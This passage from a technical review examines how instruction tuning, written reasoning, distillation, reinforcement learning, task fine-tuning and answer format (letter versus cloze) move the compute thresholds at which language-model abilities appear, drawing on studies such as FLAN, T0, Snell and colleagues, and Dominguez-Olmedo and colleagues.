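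A third difference is that T5 saw much more text for its size. An encoder-decoder uses only about half its parameters on each token, so the 6ND rule gives the 3-billion-parameter T5

6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 1 × 10²² FLOP

The same method gives about 3.6 × 10²² FLOPs for the 11-billion-parameter T5, close to the 3.3 × 10²² that Wei, Tay and colleagues list. By this estimate, the small T0 had about 1.4 times the compute of the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA that tuning had harmed. T0 lowered the parameter threshold from 68 billion to 3 billion, but its compute falls in the range FLAN left untested between its 8-billion and 68-billion-parameter models. Its result therefore doesn't by itself contradict a compute threshold just above 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

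Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, isolated the effect of the starting model. They pretrained different designs on the same 168 billion tokens with roughly equal compute, about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and tuned them all on T0's data. Before tuning, the design that GPT-3 and LaMDA use did best, but it scored only 42.4% on T0's test tasks, where guessing scores 41.7%. After tuning, the encoder-decoder with masked pretraining led by a large margin on those tasks. The encoder-decoder therefore almost certainly gained from tuning, even though it used less compute than the LaMDA model that lost accuracy.

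A further comparison, by Wang and colleagues, separates the effect of the pretraining objective from that of the architecture. They pretrained two decoder-only models on 219 billion tokens each. The first was trained only on next-token prediction. The second was trained on next-token prediction for 168 billion tokens, then on a masked objective for 51 billion, during which it could read its input in both directions. After identical tuning, the second model did significantly better. Letting the first model read in both directions only during tuning made no meaningful difference. The compute at which instruction tuning starts to help therefore depends partly on how the developer spent the pretraining compute.

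The amount of tuning also differed. Wang and colleagues used 13 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as FLAN. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) also used 13 billion to produce BLOOMZ, a tuned version of the decoder-only BLOOM family, which ranges from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. According to *BLOOM* (2022), this tuning significantly improved zero-shot performance on unseen tasks. None of these studies varied the amount of tuning while keeping the rest of FLAN's recipe fixed, so it is unknown how much the amount of tuning contributed to the harm to small models.

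Tuning helps partly by making a model less dependent on the wording of the prompt. T0's developers gave GPT-3 ten differently worded prompts for RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another. Guessing scores about 50% on this test. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the wording from its own paper and a median of 53% with the other nine. An evaluator who used one of those nine would find a much larger gain from tuning than one who used the original wording.

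### More tasks and reasoning data

The Flan 2022 collection contains 1,836 tasks, some with written reasoning. Tuning on it produced Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested which parts of the collection mattered, mostly on the 3-billion-parameter T5. The table shows percentage accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard after tuning with and without the reasoning data.

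| Tuning data | No examples, direct | No examples, steps | Few-shot, direct | Few-shot, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning data | 18.2 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| With reasoning data | 26.2 | 33.9 | 39.3 | 35.2 |

Without reasoning data in its training, few-shot chain-of-thought prompting lowered this model's score by 18 points, much like the drops for small models in the prompting experiments. With reasoning data, the drop was only 4 points, and chain-of-thought prompting without examples raised the score by 8 points. The model's size and pretraining compute stayed the same, so a threshold for chain of thought can move without any change in pretraining. The reasoning data also improved direct answers by 8 to 9 points, so it taught the model more than how to write steps.

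The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 also scored well on MMLU at low compute, reaching 52.4% with examples in the prompt after about 10²² FLOP of training. GPT-3 was still near the guessing rate of 25% at more than twice that compute. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model can beat guessing on MMLU with less than the 3 × 10²³ FLOP at which GPT-3 first did so.

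Longpre and colleagues also varied the number of tuning tasks from 8 to 1,873 on five sizes of T5. MMLU accuracy kept rising with the number of tasks for every size except the smallest. They conclude that even T5-Base, with roughly a quarter of a billion parameters, may not have exhausted its capacity. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that 40 tasks fill an 8-billion-parameter model. On tasks in the training data, accuracy peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, less so in larger models, which is some sign that tasks compete for capacity. The capacity explanation may therefore apply more to how well a model retains particular tasks than to how well it handles new ones.

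### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models directly on written steps, in a space they called a scratchpad. For addition, each training example contained the full school method, with the running total and the carry after every digit. They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits.

Models above a critical size learned to add when trained with the scratchpad, while models trained on the same kind of sums with only the answers failed even at 1 billion parameters. Wei, Tay and colleagues put the threshold for learning with the scratchpad at 40 million parameters and 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute. This is 3.2 orders of magnitude less compute than their threshold for prompted chain of thought on word problems.

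The scratchpad models were given addition, where every step follows one fixed rule, while the prompted models were given word problems, where they had to work out which steps to take. The scratchpad models also learned from 100,000 worked examples, and the prompted models saw eight.

Nye and colleagues ran two other tasks both ways, which allows a closer comparison. The tasks were evaluating polynomials and predicting the output of short artificial Python programs. The table shows percentage accuracy.

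| Task | Prompted, direct | Prompted, steps | Fine-tuned, direct | Fine-tuned, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 8.8 | 20.1 | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Python programs | 11 | 26.5 | 20 | 41.5 |

On polynomials, the researchers prompted a 137-billion-parameter model but fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter one. Even without steps, the small fine-tuned model beat the large prompted one. On Python, where model size was constant, steps and fine-tuning each helped, and combining them helped most. The 26.5% figure depends on lenient marking, because the prompted model usually stored its final result under the wrong variable name. Strict marking would have put its accuracy near zero.

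Written steps can also hurt a large model fine-tuned on too few examples. When Nye and colleagues fine-tuned the 137-billion-parameter model on only 374 problems with human-written programs, it got 10% right with direct answers and 5% with a scratchpad. Adding more programs with worked traces significantly improved the scratchpad results. Whether written steps help therefore depends on the amount of fine-tuning data as well as pretraining compute.

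### Distilling long and short reasoning

Writing out steps by hand for every task takes a lot of work, so developers now often use distillation, in which a "student" model trains on solutions written by a stronger "teacher" model. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. One teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote long solutions in which it reconsidered its own work, and another, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote short ones. A second experiment compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one.

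The scores are averages over five mathematics tests. The last column shows the student's score with the large teacher minus its score with the small one. The differences are as published and can be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Difference | Large minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | −0.8 |
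| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Training on long solutions began to work better than training on short ones between 3 and 7 billion parameters in Qwen and between 3 and 8 billion in Llama. If all the Qwen models saw 18 trillion tokens, the Qwen range corresponds to about 3 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more compute than was used to train the smallest LaMDA that gained from prompted chain of thought. Training on the large teacher's solutions began to work better than training on the small teacher's at a smaller student size, between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters in Qwen.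 The size a student needs therefore depends on what it has to imitate.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so one answer changes the five-test average by 0.7 points, more than the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The results also depend on the teacher. With long solutions from a different teacher, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the Llama scored 33.3, slightly above its score with short solutions, while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen fell to 33.5.

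Capacity can't fully explain this either. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored highest, at 45.9, when trained on one part long solutions to four parts short ones, so it could learn something from the long ones. Li, Yue and colleagues also found a much smaller gap between training on long and short solutions in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen specialised in mathematics, which suggests that small students struggle with long solutions partly because they lack background knowledge.

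Later work supports the general pattern, with exceptions. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites findings that small students learn better from short solutions and get much worse after training on even a small amount of data with long ones. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that, in some configurations only, weaker teachers produced better students at the smallest sizes and the advantage shrank as students grew. On tasks where at least one distilled student did worse than before distillation, neither the teacher's strength nor the student's size reliably predicted the results.

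### Reinforcement learning and model size

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without a teacher's solutions. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

The method has a built-in difficulty with weak models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems the model never solves provide no reward to learn from. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

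1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is 56% when p is 5%, but only 15% when p is 1% and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. A small model would therefore learn nothing from most of its training problems, while a somewhat larger one would learn from more than half. On this simple account, reinforcement learning helps more as scale grows, as in case (b) of the theory, and narrows the transition. Starting with easier problems, as in the curriculum of the paper's title, should reduce the disadvantage of small models.

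### Does training uncover an ability or create one?

Researchers have tried to answer this by letting the original model, or base model, try each problem many times. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The argument is that if the base model solves a problem within 100 attempts, reinforcement learning that makes it succeed on the first attempt has only made an existing ability more reliable.

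*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested base models and their trained versions on several mathematics benchmarks, counting a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers was correct. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models consistently overtook them as k rose to tens or hundreds.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves every problem with probability 5% per attempt. After training, it solves 60% of the problems with probability 90% per attempt and never solves the other 40%. Its accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 54%. But if both models get 18 or more attempts at each problem, the base model solves more problems, because it can occasionally solve those the trained model never does.

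*The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly finds that, on mathematical and other reasoning tasks, the current method mainly preserves the set of problems a base model can solve. It also describes an opposing view that this pattern appears only in fields where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning in other fields. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites experiments in which trained models occasionally found correct solutions that the base model could not find.

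In a different reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives credit for right answers that come from faulty reasoning. This matters when k is large. If a wrong method produces the right number in 1% of attempts, a model using it has a 63% chance of being counted as successful at k = 100. When the researchers also required the reasoning to be correct, reinforcement learning improved the results at every k. This stricter measure depends on reliable judgements of the reasoning, which is harder to check than a final number.

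Whether the base model already "has" an ability also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. A model that samples its words gives nearly any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost every correct answer. More attempts also lower the compute threshold. Suppose that all problems are equally hard and that single-attempt accuracy follows a logistic curve in log10 compute, with a midpoint of 23.5 and w = 0.4. With k = 100 attempts, the midpoint falls by 2 orders of magnitude, to 21.5, and the width from 10% to 90% accuracy shrinks from 1.76 to 1.24. Evaluators could therefore report very different compute thresholds for the same ability without changing the model or the prompt.

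Evidence from repeated sampling suggests that standard reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, with some exceptions. This evidence is less informative about other kinds of training. Addition with a scratchpad doesn't fit well with the idea that training uncovers abilities a model already has, because the models learned a written procedure from 100,000 examples and failed when trained on answers alone. Instruction tuning fits better, since FLAN's tuning was tiny compared with pretraining and didn't include the types of task it was tested on.

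### The missing untuned curve

To measure the gain from any of these methods, a researcher needs the curve for models without that training, which is becoming hard to find. Longpre and colleagues report that developers were already mixing instruction-style tasks into pretraining in 2021 and 2022, for ExT5 and GLM-130B. Ordinary web text contains similar material. T0's developers say that sites listing trivia questions with their answers amount to direct training in answering questions.

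Many recent base models have probably seen instruction data in pretraining. If so, comparing the "base" and "instruct" versions of a model measures only what the last stage of training added. Suppose instruction data is worth 0.5 orders of magnitude of compute in total (a factor of 3.2), and the base model already gained 0.3 orders from the instruction data in its pretraining. The comparison would then show a gain of only 0.2 orders (a factor of 1.6). If developers added more instruction data to the pretraining of their larger models, the measured gain would shrink with scale even if the full gain were constant.

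Older models such as LaMDA can still provide an untuned curve, but they differ from current models in training text and in many other ways. A developer who wanted an untuned curve for current models would have to pretrain a new series of models of different sizes on text with the instruction data filtered out.

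## Fine-tuning on the task and changing the answer format

Researchers can partly make up for the missing untuned curve by adding known amounts of task data and measuring how the onset moves. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models on GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of common sense) and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. They then compared the fine-tuned checkpoints with the same checkpoints given a few-shot prompt instead.

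On GSM8K, both the fine-tuned and the few-shot models wrote out their reasoning, so any shift in the onset comes from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models learned from the solutions that come with the training problems, and the few-shot prompt contained six worked examples. MMLU has no formal training set, so the researchers fine-tuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions.

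### Pretraining loss as the horizontal axis

Snell and colleagues plotted accuracy against pretraining loss instead of compute, for reasons given in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Two models with the same training compute can have different losses, because developers divide compute differently between parameters and training text. Loss measures how much a model has learned from its text, however the developer divided the compute.

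To test this, the researchers pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. All the models had the same architecture and tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. On 12 datasets, small models trained on a lot of text scored about the same as large models trained on less, when their loss was equal.

On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar tests in Chinese, scores stayed at the guessing level until loss fell to about 2.2 nats and then climbed. Nats are units based on natural logarithms, so a loss of 2.2 nats means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^−2.2, or about 11%.

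A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. If all models see the same amount of text, loss falls with the number of parameters N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^β

where L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and β are constants. If an ability appears when loss falls below η, it appears when N exceeds N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/β).

The main drawback is that losses can't be compared between models with different training text or tokenizers. In the 12-dataset study, MMLU and GSM8K both have a threshold of about 2.2 nats, but OpenLLaMA's few-shot accuracy starts to rise at 1.81 nats on MMLU and at 1.98 nats on GSM8K.

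Measuring loss on the same held-out text doesn't fully solve the problem. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ mainly in their training text, using loss on a shared set of web pages. Accuracy on MMLU began to rise at 2.32 nats in the second version and at 2.23 in the first, so at losses between those values the second was already improving while the first was still at chance. The versions have different tokenizers, which affects the loss per token, so the gap may not come entirely from what the models learned.

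### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues describe accuracy P with a hinge in loss:

P = B + S × max(E − L, 0)

Here B is the floor, S the slope and E the elbow, the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. Fine-tuning moved the elbow to a higher loss, so weaker models began to improve, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. The researchers describe this movement with what they call an emergence law:

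E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are constants for each task.

They substituted E(D) into the hinge function and fitted all the parameters together to the scores from many fine-tuning runs. An optional term raises the floor for fine-tuned models, because they pick up simple regularities from the data. On GSM8K, for example, a model that always gives the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

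To predict where few-shot accuracy will start to rise, they set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt. Suppose k = 0.004, a = 2 and C = 1.80, with natural logarithms. The elbow is then at 2.12 nats after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, 1.95 after fine-tuning on 500, and 1.81 for a prompt with five. Setting D to 50 instead of 5 would raise the last figure to 1.86, so the exact choice matters little when D is small, as they also found in tests.

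They based the predictions only on checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which were still at or very near the floor with few-shot prompts. They then fitted a hinge to the few-shot scores of all three model sizes to find the actual elbow. The last column shows how far ahead the method could predict, as a multiple of the compute of the most-trained checkpoint it used.

| Task | Predicted elbow (nats) | Actual elbow (nats) | Error | Reach |
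|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9× |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3× |

The researchers counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the actual elbow, which is a generous margin in compute. They estimate the loss of Meta's Llama 2 at 1.75 nats for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for the 70-billion one, both trained on the same amount of text. Ten times the compute thus lowered the loss by 0.25 nats, so 0.1 nats corresponds to about 2.5 times the compute. If OpenLLaMA is similar, a prediction could count as successful even if its error in compute were larger than the furthest ahead the method can predict on CommonsenseQA or CoLA. The errors in the table are smaller, at about 1.5 times the compute for MMLU and 1.8 times for CoLA.

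To find the reach, the researchers left out the latest checkpoints, one more each time, until the predictions failed. On GSM8K, the prediction failed narrowly with three checkpoints left out but succeeded with four, which gives the reach of 3.9. Stopping at the first failure would give about 1.3. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out only the last checkpoint produced an error of almost one nat.

The predictions also depended on which fine-tuning examples the researchers drew. They normally drew two random subsets of each size. On MMLU, the error was 0.24 nats with only the first set of draws and 0.07 nats with only the second.

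The researchers also tried the method on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. When prompted, each of the three Llama 2 models they tested solved less than 0.2% of the problems. Fine-tuning again moved the onset to weaker models. The emergence law predicted a few-shot onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Training a model with 325 billion parameters on Llama 2's two trillion tokens would take 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4.6 times the compute used for the largest Llama 2. The researchers could not check the prediction because Meta had not trained a model that large on the same text.

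### Methods that leave the onset in place

In an appendix, Snell and colleagues found that prefix tuning raised MMLU accuracy for checkpoints already past the onset but did not move the onset. They kept the model's parameters fixed and trained eight artificial input vectors that go before the prompt.

Going from zero to five solved examples did not meaningfully change the onset either. This contrasts with GPT-3's results on two-digit addition, where one example made a clear difference. The MMLU prompt may already make clear that the model should choose one of the listed options, leaving the examples little to add.

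Very small changes to the parameters did move the onset. Rank-1 LoRA moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers, because it only learns a simple correction to add to a model's weight matrices (the tables of numbers in its layers). At rank 1, the smallest setting, each correction is the product of two vectors, so a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns requires training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

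The researchers infer that moving the onset may require changing the model's parameters. They leave open whether prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples could also move it. Larger prefixes were unstable in training, so the comparison may understate what a trained prefix can do.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

Snell and colleagues worked mostly with a single model series. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models from many developers, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, other than training on the test questions themselves. Examples include adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting text as questions and answers, and choosing the mix of training text by its effect on benchmark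 scores.

Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so the researchers divided the models at November 2023. They fitted a hinge with an extra term:

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy expected from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the log of compute at the onset and α is the slope. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

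The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models had improved much more than newer ones, often starting from the level of random guessing.

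Two further tests support the idea that newer models had already been trained on the task. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' lead over the original versions. In the second test, a classifier was trained to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and accuracy. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K, but once the older models had been fine-tuned, it was right only 52% to 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

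Fine-tuning also changed how model families compared. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining included instruction data, seemed far better than Pythia or Llama 2 at equal compute. After the same fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

The GSM8K result has another possible explanation. Newer models may have learned more mathematics from better training text, and the older models may have learned much of the same material from the 600,000 mathematics problems. The scores would then converge even if the newer models had never been trained on anything resembling the test.

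### How far the onset moves

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning to see how the onset depends on the amount of task data. At each point they fitted the hinge to find the onset, then fitted a straight line and recorded its R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains. The shifts in the table are calculated from the published onsets.

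| Benchmark | Fine-tuning examples | Onset (FLOP) | Reduction in compute | Shift (orders of magnitude) | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | – | – | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 2.3-fold | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 12-fold | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 23-fold | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | – | – | 0.52 |
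| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 2.4-fold | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 5.2-fold | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 17-fold | 1.23 | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples lowered the pretraining compute at the MMLU onset by a factor of 23, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude, from the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to that of the 410-million-parameter one. The fine-tuning adds almost nothing to a model's compute. The full set of 100,000 questions has about 30 million tokens, so 64,000 questions have about 19 million, less than 0.01% of Pythia's 300 billion pretraining tokens.

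Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples lowered the onset for GSM8K only about fivefold, a smaller shift than for MMLU despite more training data. This would make sense if models mainly had to learn how to answer MMLU questions, but for GSM8K also had to learn how to solve the problems.

The untuned onset is less certain because the start of the rise in scores may partly reflect a change of model family. By the 6ND rule, every older model trained with less than 1.4 × 10²² FLOP is a Pythia model. Other families, which were trained on different text, enter the sample just above the fitted MMLU onset of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Even the largest Pythia, at 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, still scored around chance.

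For Pythia alone, the shift may be larger than 23-fold. No Pythia model beat guessing without fine-tuning, so the untuned onset must be above 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. The onset after fine-tuning, 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is in a range that contains only Pythia models. The reduction would then be at least 39-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude.

### Whether the climb becomes more gradual

Both studies find that more task data lowers the onset, but neither reports whether it changes the slope. Snell and colleagues fitted one slope S for all amounts of fine-tuning data, so their law assumes a constant slope on the loss axis. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted a new slope α for each amount of data but published only the onsets and fit quality. The fitted slopes aren't in either appendix.

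The rise in R² could reflect either a more gradual climb in accuracy or a shift of the curve to the left with no change in slope. A straight line fits a gradual climb better than a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, but a shift to the left can improve the fit just by moving the flat stretch out of range. The older models range from 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. For noise-free models spaced evenly over that range, a straight line has an R² of 0.77 if accuracy follows a hinge with its elbow at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Moving the elbow to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the same slope raises R² to 0.99, because most of the flat part is then outside the range.

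A better argument is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the largest older model, Llama 2 70B, scores about 70% on MMLU before fine-tuning. Accuracy then rises by 45 points over the 1.8 orders of magnitude from the onset to that model, or 25 points per order. If the onset moved left by 1.4 orders and the slope stayed the same, the hinge would predict a score of 104% for Llama 2 70B. The fine-tuned curve must therefore be less steep over at least part of the range between the new onset and that model. If the model still scores about 70% after fine-tuning, the average slope is only 14 points per order.

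The curve could also keep its original slope and level off at 70%. With the same evenly spaced models, such a curve would give an R² of about 0.92 even without noise, slightly below the reported 0.95. This is only weak evidence for a more gradual climb, because the real models are not evenly spaced. The estimate of the untuned slope may also be too steep, since part of that rise may come from the change of model family.

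The two studies also measure slope on different axes. When models differ only in size, a hinge with slope S in loss has this slope per order of magnitude of compute just after the elbow:

S × β × ln 10 × (E − L∞)

If L∞ is 1.0 nats, an elbow at 2.0 gives a slope 25% steeper than an elbow at 1.8. So if the slope in loss is constant, fine-tuning makes the start of the climb steeper in compute. However, the MMLU scores of the models from before November 2023 suggest a more gradual climb overall. Snell and colleagues could test their assumption of a constant slope by refitting the same runs with a separate slope for each amount of data.

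### Answering by letter or by full text

Multiple-choice tests come in two formats. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options:

```
Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
D. Helium
Answer:
```

In the multiple-choice format, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four answer letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator calculates how likely the model is to continue with "Oxygen", "Carbon dioxide" and so on, and counts the most likely answer as the model's choice.

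The lettered format requires a model to match its answer to the right symbol. Strong models do this reliably. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) compares the two formats on Codex and reports informally that lettered prompts seemed robust to changes in wording and symbols. Weak models have more trouble, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that smaller models are especially prone to choosing A.

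Evaluators normally use the letter format for MMLU and the cloze format for HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a school science test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran all three benchmarks both ways. The table shows the size of the estimated difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Letters | Letters, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
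| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Newer models had a large lead only when they answered by letter without the extra fine-tuning. If they knew much more science than older models trained with equal compute, they should also have had a large lead in the cloze format. The researchers conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more.

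The format also changed the shape of the curves. On ARC and HellaSwag, accuracy rose smoothly with compute in the cloze format, but with lettered answers it stayed near the guessing level until about 10²² to 10²³ FLOP and then rose sharply, as it does on MMLU. The MMLU curve also became smoother with cloze. Both formats used the same questions and trained weights, so the long flat stretch must come from the lettered format.

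This explanation differs from the argument about all-or-nothing scoring. When the researchers replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which is continuous, the sharp improvement remained on all three lettered tests. In these tests, the score is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. If the model can't connect letters with options, those probabilities are a poor measure of what it knows, even with a continuous score.

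Having to answer by letter may not fully explain the MMLU threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports that performance on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with a similar prompt format, improved steadily from the start. The paper explains that MMLU is harder because it requires outside knowledge, while RACE provides the passage that contains the answer. If the models also answered RACE by letter, then weaker models could already use letters on easier questions.

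The cloze format never presents the options together, so the model can't compare them or interpret an answer such as "none of the above". In the published plots, MMLU accuracy reaches only about 50% with cloze and about 70% with letters. An evaluator who reported the better of the two scores for each model would therefore get a curve whose slope changes abruptly where the letter score overtakes the cloze score.

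Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend cloze for evaluators who want to predict accuracy from small models. They say this advice is consistent with OLMES, an evaluation standard that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2024. Researchers are still studying which format to use. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) tests 22 models in both formats, with and without solved examples, to see how the effect of format varies between models and tasks.

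The amount of compute at which models learn to answer by letter does not seem to be fixed. Older base models needed roughly 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, but fine-tuning on 64,000 questions lowered the MMLU onset to less than 10²¹. The skill also doesn't transfer perfectly to new letters. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. After fine-tuning, newer models still led older ones by 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, down from 3.6. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, fine-tuning cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not statistically significant.

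### Whether a fine-tuned model counts as the same model

One objection to all these results is that fine-tuning creates a different model, so the 23-fold shift shows how much compute a trained specialist needs and leaves the original model's threshold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly accept this. They describe the fine-tuned curves as scaling laws for specialist models, which may be the right ones for some tasks or for safety. The specialist curve is useful for estimating what a model could do after a user fine-tunes it, but predicting its answers to an ordinary prompt requires the untuned curve.

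The objection is weaker for MMLU than for GSM8K. The MMLU cloze results show that small models already had some of the relevant knowledge before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning questions came from other benchmarks, and the same fine-tuning also removed most of the gap between older and newer models on lettered ARC and HellaSwag. The success of rank-1 LoRA suggests that the models needed only a small adjustment. These results fit the view that fine-tuning reveals an ability that the test format had hidden.

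GSM8K has no answer options, so researchers can't use cloze to check what the models knew before fine-tuning. The onset on GSM8K kept falling as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 64,000 to 320,000. That is a lot of examples for learning only a format, so some of the training probably taught the models mathematics.

A threshold remains after fine-tuning, although the fitted onsets move to smaller models. In an earlier version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) wrote that emergent behaviour would "largely vanish" after the adjustment. Their 2025 wording, that it disappears gradually as models train on the task, describes the results better. They also warned in 2024 that the adjustment takes considerable fine-tuning and that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks.

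Snell and colleagues say they don't know why fine-tuning moves the onset. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or it may speed up a change in the model that further pretraining would have produced later. They tried LoRA only on MMLU, so the LoRA results can't show which explanation applies to GSM8K.

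## Released models tested with and without written reasoning

The fine-tuning experiments relied on models whose weights and training compute were public. Developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 publish neither. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), US developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that training compute was among the topics they disclosed least. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

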